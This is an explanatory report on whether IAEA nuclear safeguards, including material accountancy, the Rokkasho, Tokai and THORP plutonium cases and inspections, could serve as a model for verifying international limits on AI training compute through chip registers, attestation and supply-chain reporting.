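# Nuclear Safeguards as a Model for Verifying Limits on AI Training Compute

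## The training limit to be verified and the IAEA system taken as a model

Nuclear safeguards are the measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organization in Vienna, verifies that states do not use civil nuclear material or facilities to make weapons. Several researchers have proposed a similar system for artificial intelligence, in which states would agree on a limit to the amount of computation anyone may use to train an AI model, and inspectors would check that nobody exceeds it. Proponents borrow much of the nuclear vocabulary. How much of the practice they can also borrow depends on the details of both nuclear safeguards and AI training, starting with what a training run is.

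### What a limit on training would limit

The AI models at issue here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, which are set during a training run. The training program takes a batch of data, such as text with the next word hidden, and compares the model's predictions with the right answers. It then calculates what small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch. For the largest models, this continues for weeks or months. The longest stage is pretraining, which gives a model its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) calls it the most expensive and time-consuming part of building a large language model. Developers then train the model further, partly by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Using the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called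 inference and does not change the parameters.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication in the format that computers use for numbers with fractions. FLOP/s is the speed at which hardware performs these operations. A limit on training compute caps the total and does not directly restrict speed.

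There are two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. Each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way through the model, and about four more to work out the corrections. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of training data comes to 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

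The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × share of the peak achieved × time.

Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick chip (hence "H100-equivalent"), has a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in a number format common in training. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years to complete an illustrative training run of 10^26 FLOP. Completing the run in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s.

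Ordinary processors could do the same arithmetic, but far too slowly. AI chips are fast because they carry out huge numbers of multiplications at once. In the usual training method, the chips pool their corrections after each batch before starting the next, so developers put them close together, with fast links and a great deal of electricity and cooling. Frontier training therefore happens in large data centers. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, gives the example of the Stargate facility in Texas, where OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model.

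How much a chip count helps to verify a rule of the form "no run above X FLOP" depends on the size of the site. At a small site, a reliable count provides much of the information a verifier needs. A thousand H100s running at full peak for a year perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so on their own they would need more than three years to complete a run of 10^26. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the count provides little evidence of compliance, because those chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days at 40% of peak, and they can serve paying customers one month and train a new model the next. The verifier therefore has to learn what the chips were doing and for how long. It must also learn whether work at several sites, or in several separate months, went into the same model.

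A treaty's text would need to say whether further training of an existing model adds to the old total or starts again from zero. It would also need to say whether experiments count as part of a run. For example, UA.News reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale internal research when it postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model from November 2026 to January.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Holliday, suggested a pause of about ten years in which manufacturers would stop making chips capable of training and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. Verifiers would then have little need to check how newly made chips are used, but the chips in today's data centers can do both training and inference.

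### No binding limit as of December 2026

No binding international limit on training compute appears to exist as of December 2026. The United States and China, home to the leading developers, agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that in November the two countries' presidents agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included that understanding. The same article reports that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

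None of the declarations that other governments have signed comes close to a cap on compute. Japan, Canada, Norway and others, along with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, backed a French initiative on risk management, accountability and sharing information about threats. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* describes the text as non-binding. On 21 September more than 20 countries called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models, but the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and France did not sign, according to The Standard's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*. The UN General Assembly plans an informal plenary for 15 December. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes it as preparation for a May 2027 dialogue on AI governance, with the power to enforce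 rules still unsettled.

Not all supporters of a slowdown want to express it in FLOP. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed on 30 November that US law should hold back the most powerful models. It could do so by limiting the computing power that companies devote to expanding capabilities, or by forbidding them to train and deploy models that have reached a certain level of capability without adequate safety measures. He prefers the second option. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that he had conceded in September that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable. The question about safeguards is therefore whether states could check a compute limit the way they check nuclear material, if they did agree on one.

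### What the IAEA does, and for whom

The nuclear system also began with a declaration. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada called for enforceable safeguards against the destructive use of atomic energy, but conceded that no safeguards could by themselves guarantee that a nation bent on aggression would not produce weapons. According to *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020), exporters of reactors and uranium at first required their customers to declare that they would use them peacefully, and some sent their own inspectors to check. States founded the IAEA in 1957 to both promote and control nuclear energy. Its first safeguards procedures, in 1959, applied to one research reactor in Japan that ran on Canadian uranium.

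The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, turned these arrangements into a general duty. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone else. All other parties promise not to make or acquire any, and to conclude safeguards agreements with the IAEA so that it can verify this. Every party also agrees to pursue disarmament. As Carlson and colleagues point out, the treaty does not forbid all military use of nuclear energy, and a state may, for example, put a reactor in a submarine.

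The IAEA's powers in a country depend on the kind of agreement it has there. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a non-nuclear-weapon state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The template is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The Additional Protocol, whose model text the agency's board approved in May 1997, supplements such an agreement. It obliges the state to declare more and gives inspectors wider access, so that the system can offer assurance about undeclared activities as well as declared ones, as an IAEA booklet explains. The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary-offer agreements, under which they choose which civil facilities to offer and the agency chooses which of those to inspect.

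This last arrangement matters for the comparison with AI because the United States and China, the countries a compute limit would have to bind first, are both nuclear-weapon states. Neither has ever been subject to the comprehensive system that proponents take as their model.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025. Of these, 144 also had an Additional Protocol and 47 did not.

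Safeguards under a comprehensive agreement follow a cycle of declaration, verification and conclusion. The state runs its own accounting system for nuclear material, divides its facilities into areas with separate books, and reports to the agency what each area holds, receives and ships. The agency checks the books with its own measurements and observations. For each area, INFCIRC/153 specifies a technical conclusion that gives the amount of material unaccounted for over a period (the gap between the books and the measured stock), with the limits of accuracy. The agency also draws a yearly conclusion about the state as a whole, based on all it knows about that state. If it finds non-compliance, the matter goes to its Board of Governors and then to the UN Security Council.

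IAEA staff work out the routes by which a given state could obtain material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. The agency checks short routes, and those through the most sensitive material, more often and more intensively.

The conclusion is only as reliable as the two steps before it. Thirteen states with little nuclear material still have an old form of exemption that suspends their duty to send an initial report and the IAEA's right to verify. The IAEA says it can no longer draw a safeguards conclusion for those states.

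In nuclear safeguards, a state's declaration is correct if everything it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes verifying both as a requirement of the IAEA's task. Suppose a state declares ten cylinders of uranium, and inspectors find all ten with the stated contents. The declaration is correct. It would still be incomplete if the state kept an eleventh cylinder in a shed without declaring it, and measuring the first ten would not reveal the omission.

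### Accounting, site security and inspection

The IAEA's safeguards tools can be sorted into three groups, though the IAEA does not use this grouping itself: accounting for the material, securing and watching the sites, and sending inspectors. Paragraph 29 of INFCIRC/153 names two safeguards measures and ranks them. It calls material accountancy a measure "of fundamental importance" and containment and surveillance "important complementary measures". Containment mostly means seals, and surveillance means cameras and other monitors. Together they show whether anyone has moved or opened what inspectors verified earlier. When the IAEA (2014) explained its newer method of planning safeguards state by state, it reaffirmed that material accountancy and its verification in the field would remain at the core.

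Inspection is part of these measures, since inspectors take the measurements, compare them with the accounting records and check the seals. The term "site security" covers two things that nuclear practice keeps separate. Physical protection, which includes guards, fences and rules about who may enter, is the state's duty and is meant to stop thieves and saboteurs. The IAEA uses seals and cameras because the state itself might cheat.

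IAEA safeguards mainly track nuclear material. Computation leaves behind no material to measure, so proponents treat chips as the counterpart of nuclear material. But a compute limit restricts what people do with chips, which makes a chip resemble a reactor as much as it resembles fuel. The first version of IAEA safeguards, as Carlson and colleagues describe it, covered two kinds of diversion. An operator could remove fuel from the reactor, or could leave the fuel in place and misuse the reactor by inserting undeclared uranium to make plutonium. The AI counterparts would be moving chips to a secret site and carrying out a forbidden training run on registered chips in a registered building.

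### The case for the transfer

The argument that a system like this could verify a limit on AI training rests on six premises. All six are necessary, though a weak one may only lower the confidence that verification can give.

1. Dangerous training needs many specialized chips. The hope rests on how frontier AI works at present: *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds "a significant source of leverage" in its reliance on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain. If a few hundred ordinary computers were enough, a watch on AI chips would miss the danger.

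2. Verifiers can count those chips. They would need to know how many exist, of which types, and who holds them, and to check the holders' records against the hardware.

3. Verifiers can keep the counted chips under watch. A count is out of date as soon as someone moves a rack of servers, unless seals, cameras or some other means show that nothing has changed.

4. Inspectors can establish what the counted chips computed, at an acceptable cost in secrets. The operators have trade secrets and their governments may have military ones, and both have to be willing to let the inspectors in.

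5. Verifiers can find hidden chips. This is completeness again: a perfect audit of every registered data center says nothing about one that a state kept off the register.

6. Inspectors detect a breach in time, and states answer it. "In time" means while a response can still make a difference, which for a training run may be a matter of weeks. The answer has to be costly enough that a government tempted to cheat would expect to lose by it.

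## How material accountancy works for plutonium and uranium

Proponents of a chip register hope verifiers can keep track of AI chips much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material, which it has done with mixed success. Inspectors can count reactor fuel because it comes in numbered assemblies. But plutonium in a processing plant is a liquid or a powder, so they have to measure it, and at a large plant the measurement errors over a year can add up to enough plutonium for many bombs.

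Both uranium and plutonium can fuel a reactor or a weapon. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to a few percent for most reactors and much further for weapons. Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium absorbs neutrons. To extract it, a reprocessing plant chops up spent fuel, dissolves it in acid, and separates the plutonium and the remaining uranium from the waste.

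Mining and ore processing fall outside safeguards under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's template for comprehensive agreements. The full procedures begin once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. The state sends an initial report of all the nuclear material it holds, and the accounts start from that report.

### From the plant's books to the inspectors' check

The IAEA studies the plant's design and then draws the boundaries of its material balance areas, each of which has separate books. The agency must be able to determine how much material crosses each boundary and, when necessary, how much is inside each area. Under INFCIRC/153, a state can ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets.

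Within each area, the IAEA picks key measurement points, where the material is in a measurable form. These points include inputs, outputs, storage and the waste that leaves the process. In a reprocessing plant, the main input point is a tank called an accountancy vessel. Operators work out the volume of dissolved fuel in the tank and analyze a sample for its plutonium concentration.

The operator must keep accounting and operating records for at least five years. Accounting records list each batch of material and every change in the stock. Operating records document how the plant ran and how staff calibrated instruments and took samples. The operator records plutonium in grams. For enriched uranium, the operator records both the total weight and the weight of uranium-235, because otherwise someone could replace a cylinder of enriched uranium with natural uranium of the same weight without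 the records showing it. The records also include changes caused by nuclear reactions and decay, such as when a reactor produces plutonium or when one plutonium isotope slowly decays into americium.

The state then sends the agency reports based on these records. An inventory change report lists receipts, shipments and other changes batch by batch, and is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred. About once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory by measuring everything on hand. The result is a physical inventory listing with a separate entry for each batch. The state attaches this listing to a material balance report, which compares the recorded stock with the stock found and is due within 30 days of the inventory. In the IAEA (2017) reporting format, both the change report and the listing give each batch a code for its measurement point, which helps inspectors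 trace a particular drum through the paperwork. If the state has reason to think that an unusual incident has caused a loss above an agreed limit, it must send a special report without delay.

Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's records and update the book inventory. During or soon after the stocktaking, they check the material. They count and weigh items, measure radiation and take samples for analysis, usually on a random selection. They may also watch the operator take samples and obtain duplicates. They may check the calibration of the plant's instruments or bring their own.

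The independent measurements matter because an operator can hide a theft in more than one way. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) describes "diversion into MUF", in which the operator removes material, keeps accurate records, and hopes that the gap will pass for measurement error. The operator can also leave the missing material in the records so that the accounts balance. An inspector will then discover the theft only by measuring the right container and finding that it holds less than recorded. An operator can also overstate the amount that went into waste, so inspectors need to verify discards as well as products.

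### The material balance equation

At the end of an accounting period, the material unaccounted for is

MUF = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − closing inventory.

The part in brackets is the book inventory. "Receipts" here covers every increase, including plutonium made in a reactor, and "shipments" covers every decrease, including waste and radioactive decay. The operator measures the opening and closing inventories at the two stocktakings.

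Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg, so its books show 120 kg at the end of the year. If the stocktaking finds 118.5 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1.5 kg, an apparent loss. A negative MUF is an apparent gain.

Whether 1.5 kg is worrying depends on how well the plant measures. Each of the four quantities has an error, and the errors combine into the standard error of the MUF, written σMUF. If they are independent of one another,

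σMUF = √(σ²opening + σ²receipts + σ²shipments + σ²closing).

Measurement error alone will produce a gap smaller than one σMUF about two-thirds of the time, and smaller than two σMUF about 95% of the time. If σMUF in the example is 1 kg, a MUF of 1.5 kg is unremarkable. According to the IAEA's glossary, analysts typically set the alarm threshold at two or three σMUF, depending on how many false alarms they will accept.

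Repeating a measurement reduces only some kinds of error. Suppose 8,000 kg of plutonium arrive at a plant in 400 batches of 20 kg, and each measurement is off by about 1%. If the errors are random, most of them cancel out, and the total is off by only about 4 kg. But errors that all come from one badly calibrated instrument, which the glossary calls systematic error, go in the same direction and add up to 80 kg.

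MUF also has physical causes. Powder sticks to equipment and collects in cracks and corners, and a stocktaking may miss this material, known as holdup. Some plutonium ends up in scrap and in cladding hulls (the chopped-up metal tubes that held the fuel), where instruments measure it poorly.

### Fuel assemblies, powders and solutions

Some MUF is therefore normal at what the IAEA calls a bulk handling facility, where material is loose enough to pour, pump or divide. Enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants are all bulk handling facilities. Most reactors and fuel stores are item facilities, where the material stays inside discrete objects, such as fuel assemblies, that nobody opens. Inspectors identify and count the assemblies, check that they are intact, and use radiation measurements to make sure they are not dummies.

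At an item facility, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. If the books list 200 assemblies and inspectors find 199, measurement error can't explain the difference. Either the records are wrong or an assembly is missing. The IAEA sets a significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg, which is roughly the amount in two spent assemblies from a common type of reactor, so a count can reveal a loss of that size. AI chips can also be counted, which makes them much more like fuel assemblies than plutonium solution and is encouraging for proposals to register chips.

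Counting fuel assemblies does not, however, determine how much plutonium they contain. Before reprocessing, the recorded amount is an estimate based on how the reactor ran. The first good measurement comes when a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel. The gap between the estimate and the measurement is called the shipper/receiver difference, and both reprocessing cases described below involved one.

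The IAEA publishes the standard error it expects when a bulk facility closes its material balance, as a percentage of the material involved. The expected error is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.3% for uranium fuel fabrication, 0.5% for plutonium fuel fabrication, 1% for plutonium reprocessing, 4% for stored scrap and 25% for stored waste.

These percentages matter less for uranium than for plutonium. A hypothetical fuel plant that handles 500 tonnes a year of uranium enriched to 4% would process 20,000 kg of uranium-235, so an error of 0.3% would be 60 kg. That is less than the significant quantity for uranium at such low enrichment, which is 75 kg of uranium-235, and the uranium would still need further enrichment before it could be used in a weapon. Separated plutonium needs no enrichment, and its significant quantity is about a tenth as large.

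### A plant the size of Rokkasho

The Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant in northern Japan can handle about 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If 1% of that is plutonium, 8,000 kg will pass through the plant annually. With the IAEA's expected error of 1%, σMUF is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The amount that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. To keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, they must ignore any MUF below 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. If the true loss is exactly 132 kg, measurement error will push the MUF below that alarm level half the time. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss must be twice as large, at 3.29 standard errors or about 263 kg.

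| Plutonium lost in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | about 16 | 50% |
| 263 kg | about 33 | 95% |

The second row shows that a yearly balance is barely more likely to raise an alarm when a bomb's worth of plutonium is missing than when none is.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached much the same result in 1990, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005), a paper by Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the IAEA's performance at such plants. Lyman reports that Miller used the same factor of 3.29 and the same 1% error, and arrived at 246 kg for Rokkasho. That figure implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg of plutonium, slightly less than the round number used here.

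The IAEA set the 1% figure in the 1970s, based on operating experience, as a value that plants could achieve under normal conditions. The figure is still in the 2022 glossary, but it does not come from measurements at Rokkasho, and a modern plant may do better. Even with half the error, the smallest loss the plant could detect would be about 130 kg. To detect a loss of 8 kg with a single yearly balance, it would need a standard error of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of its throughput.

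The IAEA once used the factor of 3.29 to set an "accountancy verification goal", a target based on what measurements at a given plant could detect. Its revised criteria of 1991 omitted the term. Lyman reports that some people saw the change as an attempt to tighten standards, but he suspects it may have hidden an embarrassing weakness.

He also suggests accepting more false alarms, as people do at airport security. This would help very little for a yearly balance at Rokkasho. If inspectors accepted a false alarm rate of 20%, the chance of an alarm after an 8 kg loss would rise only to about 23%. They would be investigating the plant every few years and would still have little idea whether a particular alarm indicated a real loss.

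### Near-real-time accountancy and its limits

In near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps detailed, up-to-date data on stocks and movements and shares them with the IAEA almost as they come in, so that both can close a balance much more often than once a year. About 154 kg of plutonium would pass through a plant of Rokkasho's size in a week. A standard error of 1 percent is then 1.5 kg, and 3.29 standard errors come to about 5 kg. On these figures, a sudden theft of 8 kg would stand out. Miller also found that weekly balances could in principle detect such a theft.

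The trouble is the inventory. According to Lyman, a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, including the time to clean out the equipment, so operators cannot do one every week. They have to measure or estimate what is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running. If there were 200 kg in process and the operator could measure it to within 3%, each inventory would have a standard error of 6 kg. A weekly balance depends on two such inventories. If their errors were independent, these alone would push the detectable loss up to about 28 kg. (These are illustrative numbers, and the real ones depend on the plant.)

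Gradual theft is harder to detect. Taking 8 kg over a year means removing about 150 grams a week, far too little for any weekly balance to reveal. Analysts can add up the weekly gaps and look for a trend. This helps against random errors, but not much against a badly calibrated instrument, which could produce the same trend.

In-line instruments, which take readings from pipes and tanks during operation, can make the running inventory more accurate and more frequent, but they also have calibration errors. Cameras and other surveillance provide a different kind of evidence. INFCIRC/153 encourages the IAEA to use containment and surveillance to help ensure that flow measurements are complete, meaning that no material bypasses the meter. If inspectors can show that nobody opened an unexpected route out of a process cell, they have some reason to think that 8 kg did not leave by that route, even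 if the material balance is very imprecise. This evidence has no standard error, and its strength depends on whether the inspectors have covered all the routes.

Rokkasho was meant to combine these measures. An international team had been developing its safeguards since the early 1990s, and Lyman considered the system the state of the art, but he had seen no report claiming that it could meet the IAEA's detection goals. Members of the team credited their success mainly to "open and full cooperation" between the agency, Japan and the operator. Lyman pointed out that a government that wanted to cheat would not offer that. He also objected that the IAEA would share an on-site laboratory with the operator instead of having its own, which creates an opportunity for tampering.

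Lyman was writing in 2005, when Rokkasho was in startup testing. More than twenty years later, the plant still has no record of full commercial operation against which to check his doubts. As of January 2026, its completion had been postponed 27 times and was planned for the Japanese fiscal year ending in March 2027, according to Jiji Press' *柏崎刈羽、今月２０日にも再稼働* (2026).

### Missing plutonium at Tokai and THORP

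Some older plants have poor track records. Lyman describes two cases at Tokai, a nuclear site on Japan's Pacific coast. One involved a plant that made fuel from plutonium powder. Powder stuck to the insides of its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium, and by 1994 the MUF had grown to about 69 kg. The operator could measure this holdup without removing it, but only with an uncertainty of about 15%. Even if all 69 kg were in the gloveboxes, the measurement could be off by about 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out that a significant quantity was missing.

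The agency wanted the operator to cut open the gloveboxes and measure the plutonium directly. The operator refused until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant and spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment. In November 1996 it announced that the material unaccounted for (MUF) was below 10 kg. Most of the plutonium had been in the plant all along, but showing this took more than two years after the disclosure.

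The larger shortfall was at Tokai's reprocessing plant, which began operating in 1977. In January 2003, Japan acknowledged that the plutonium measured at the plant over its lifetime was 206 kg less than the amount estimated to be in the incoming fuel. This was nearly 3% of the estimated total and more than 25 significant quantities. A few months later, Japan attributed 106 kg of the shortfall to liquid waste, 12 kg to cladding hulls and 29 kg to decay into americium, which left 59 kg unexplained.

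Lyman found it unclear how Japan could be so precise about plutonium in hulls and waste. His doubt is reasonable, because if the IAEA's 25% error for stored waste is any guide to the liquid waste at Tokai, the 106 kg has a standard error of about 26 kg, or three significant quantities. The 59 kg that remained unexplained is a little over 0.8% of the plutonium that had gone through the plant. A systematic error of 1% could account for all of it, but so could a theft of enough plutonium for seven bombs, and the accounts are not enough to tell the two apart. Lyman reports no evidence that anyone took the plutonium.

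The discrepancy at THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in northwest England, was caused by a leak in a pipe that fed one of the plant's two accountancy vessels. By the time the operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), found the leak in April 2005, about 83 cubic meters of dissolved fuel had escaped. The fuel contained an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium (almost 24 significant quantities).

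The leak at THORP went unnoticed for about eight months. Several of the plant's safety indicators were malfunctioning, and the first warning came in March 2005, when BNFL's safeguards department spotted an abnormal shipper/receiver difference. It took another month to confirm the cause. Material accountancy therefore detected the leak before the safety systems did, but extremely slowly. The plant had lost plutonium at an average rate of nearly three significant quantities a month, while Euratom, the European inspectorate responsible for the plant, was supposed to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

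In February 2005, while the leak was under way, an audit reported a separate plutonium MUF of 29.6 kg at Sellafield. BNFL replied that this did not mean any material had left its plants and that THORP's systems for estimating plutonium were the most advanced in the world. Four years earlier, officials from BNFL and Euratom had described near-real-time accountancy at THORP as fully operational, a claim Lyman calls a bluff. After the leak, BNFL concluded in its own review that the accounting system was designed to provide overall balances, not to track material closer to real time.

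The location of the leak probably explains part of the delay, because the solution escaped before reaching the vessel where staff would have measured it. Frequent balances further along the process could have looked normal because the missing plutonium had never entered them. The loss would appear only in a comparison with the estimates for the original fuel, which are much less precise. THORP therefore suggests that a fast, accurate balance can miss a large loss just outside its boundary, but it is weak evidence that near-real-time accountancy fails on material it has already measured.

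### What a balanced account proves

At an item facility, a balanced account is strong evidence that no declared material is missing, because all of it must be there if every assembly on the list is present, genuine and intact.

For a bulk plant, the same result only sets an upper limit on the loss. A plant of Rokkasho's size could close its year with a MUF of exactly zero even if a thief had taken 80 kg, because the instruments could have overstated the closing inventory by that much, an error of ordinary size. Inspectors could rule out only losses above about 132 kg with 95% confidence. A large MUF does not prove theft either, since the plutonium may be stuck in a glovebox or lying under a broken pipe.

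Even an accurate account covers only declared material. An undeclared cylinder in a shed would not cause a discrepancy in the account, and neither would undeclared uranium irradiated in a declared reactor.

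## Accounting for AI chips from factory to data center

Inspectors could count AI chips one by one, like fuel assemblies, so a chip register would avoid the measurement errors of plutonium accountancy. Each chip can also carry a manufacturer's serial number. At a reprocessing plant like Rokkasho, the error grows with the amount of plutonium processed, but checking a register of 20 million chips would still reveal that ten were missing.

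The accounts can also fail if a chip has left its registered location, been replaced by a dummy, or never been registered. A count reveals missing chips but does not by itself reveal dummies. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 American indictment of three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men smuggled servers to China and set up non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

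In a fuel store, inspectors detect dummies by measuring radiation. For chips, they can instead check a secret key that the manufacturer puts into each one. The verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the verifier checks the signature. A replica without the key cannot pass this check, which is called attestation. The key must be well protected, because anyone who extracts it can make another device pass for the registered chip. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought existing chips were probably not secure against the most capable states.

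Detecting unlisted chips requires an independent record of how many chips exist, because checking the listed chips cannot reveal any others. That record has to come from the factories.

A register would also have to specify which chips it covers. Scher and Thiergart borrow the criteria of US export controls, which look at a chip's performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether the maker markets it for data centers. Consumer graphics cards mostly fall outside such definitions. The register would have to record the type of chips as well as their number, because computing power varies by type. Accounts for enriched uranium similarly record the weight of uranium-235 as well as the total weight. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the chips it makes with Google. According to the research institute Epoch AI, they had the computing power of 2 million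 H100s.

### Who would report at each step

The main argument for a register is that few companies make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes tracking every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data center. The table adds resale and disposal to these stages.

| Step | Who would report | Dominant firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
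| Fabrication | Chip factory | TSMC, using machines that only ASML makes |
| Memory | Memory maker | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Packaging | Packaging plant | TSMC |
| Server assembly | Server builder | Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte, HPE |
| Sale | Chip designer, distributor, reseller | Nvidia; TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow; many small resellers |
| Installation | Data center operator | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle |
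| Resale | Seller and buyer | None |
| Failure and destruction | Operator and recycler | None |

The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic. It prints many copies of a chip on a silicon wafer, using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities worldwide that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins each logic chip to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the chip from sitting idle.

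At this stage, chips differ from fuel assemblies because some of the copies on every wafer are defective, and a factory could divert good ones by recording them as scrap. Memory deliveries provide a partial check. If a chip model needs eight memory stacks and the memory makers delivered eight million stacks for it, the packaging plant should have produced about a million finished chips. To hide the diversion, a factory would have to falsify its own records and also get a memory maker to falsify its delivery records.

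Koopmanschap and Barten consider chip tracking sufficient, as of 2026, to keep new chips under control. If tracking failed, states could halt production at the few plants involved, and nobody could yet build a covert factory for frontier chips. However, they assess only technical feasibility and assume that each state carries out its part honestly. Much of the supply chain also runs through places outside the main parties to a compute limit, notably Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose governments would also have to accept the reporting. China's own chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series, would need equivalent reports from Chinese factories.

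More companies become involved when the chips are sold. Some customers buy from Nvidia or a server builder, and others from resellers, which are numerous, small and spread around the world. Avellar and Grunewald think it is infeasible to follow every chip through its sales documents and would trace a random sample. Requiring companies to report each transfer to a register would make tracing easier, especially if the seller and the buyer both had to report. A chip that the seller recorded as sent but the buyer never recorded as received would then show up as a discrepancy.

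Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These companies already keep inventories of their equipment, which could supply most of the entries in a chip register.

An owner could also secretly sell working chips and report them as failed. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. That is only about five chips, so the rate is uncertain. At that rate, owners of 20 million chips would report about 90,000 failures a year, and false reports could be hidden among them. Inspectors would therefore want to see each failed chip, or watch someone destroy it, before removing it from the register.

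### A hardware inventory modeled on the nuclear one

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for counterparts in AI model development and computing hardware to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state, including the physical inventory listing. She sorted the tools by whether their information comes from the state itself, the agency's own activities, such as inspections, or other sources. For each counterpart, she considered how technically complex it would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to adopt it, and whether it could start within about a year or would take far longer.

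Krawec's counterpart to the inventory listing is a "hardware inventory report", in which the AI developer or data center operator would list all the hardware in use at a site, including chips, ordinary processors, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems. The report would go confidentially to a central authority, as states' declarations go to the IAEA. She rates its current feasibility as low because no authority exists that could demand it.

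That rating is weak evidence about whether the report would work under an agreement. States that agreed on a limit for training compute would presumably also set up a body to verify it, and Krawec herself calls the idea "conceptually sound". Servers and cooling units are also much easier to list than plutonium in pipes.

Krawec gives her highest rating to open-source collection because a research group could build it without permission from any government or company. The IAEA has a database, updated twice a day, that automatically gathers news, government publications, scientific articles and social media posts relevant to nuclear safeguards. Software tags each item by country and facility and estimates its relevance, and then an analyst confirms or discards it. A similar database for AI chips could collect company announcements, patents and shipping data. But the rating measures how easily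 someone could start. Krawec accepts that the database's coverage would have gaps, and public sources cannot show that an owner's list of chips is complete.

### What outsiders can already count

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to unspecified owners in China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. They also report that Epoch had located facilities housing about 15% of the total.

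The 20.2 million figure counts H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten's wording suggests individual chips. The figure for located facilities is also out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered. By the end of March 2026, Epoch AI had located 5.2 million of the 20.2 million, or 26%. In September, its *AI data centers* put its coverage at 44% of global AI computing power across 86 sites. A copy of its table from the end of November lists 99 sites.

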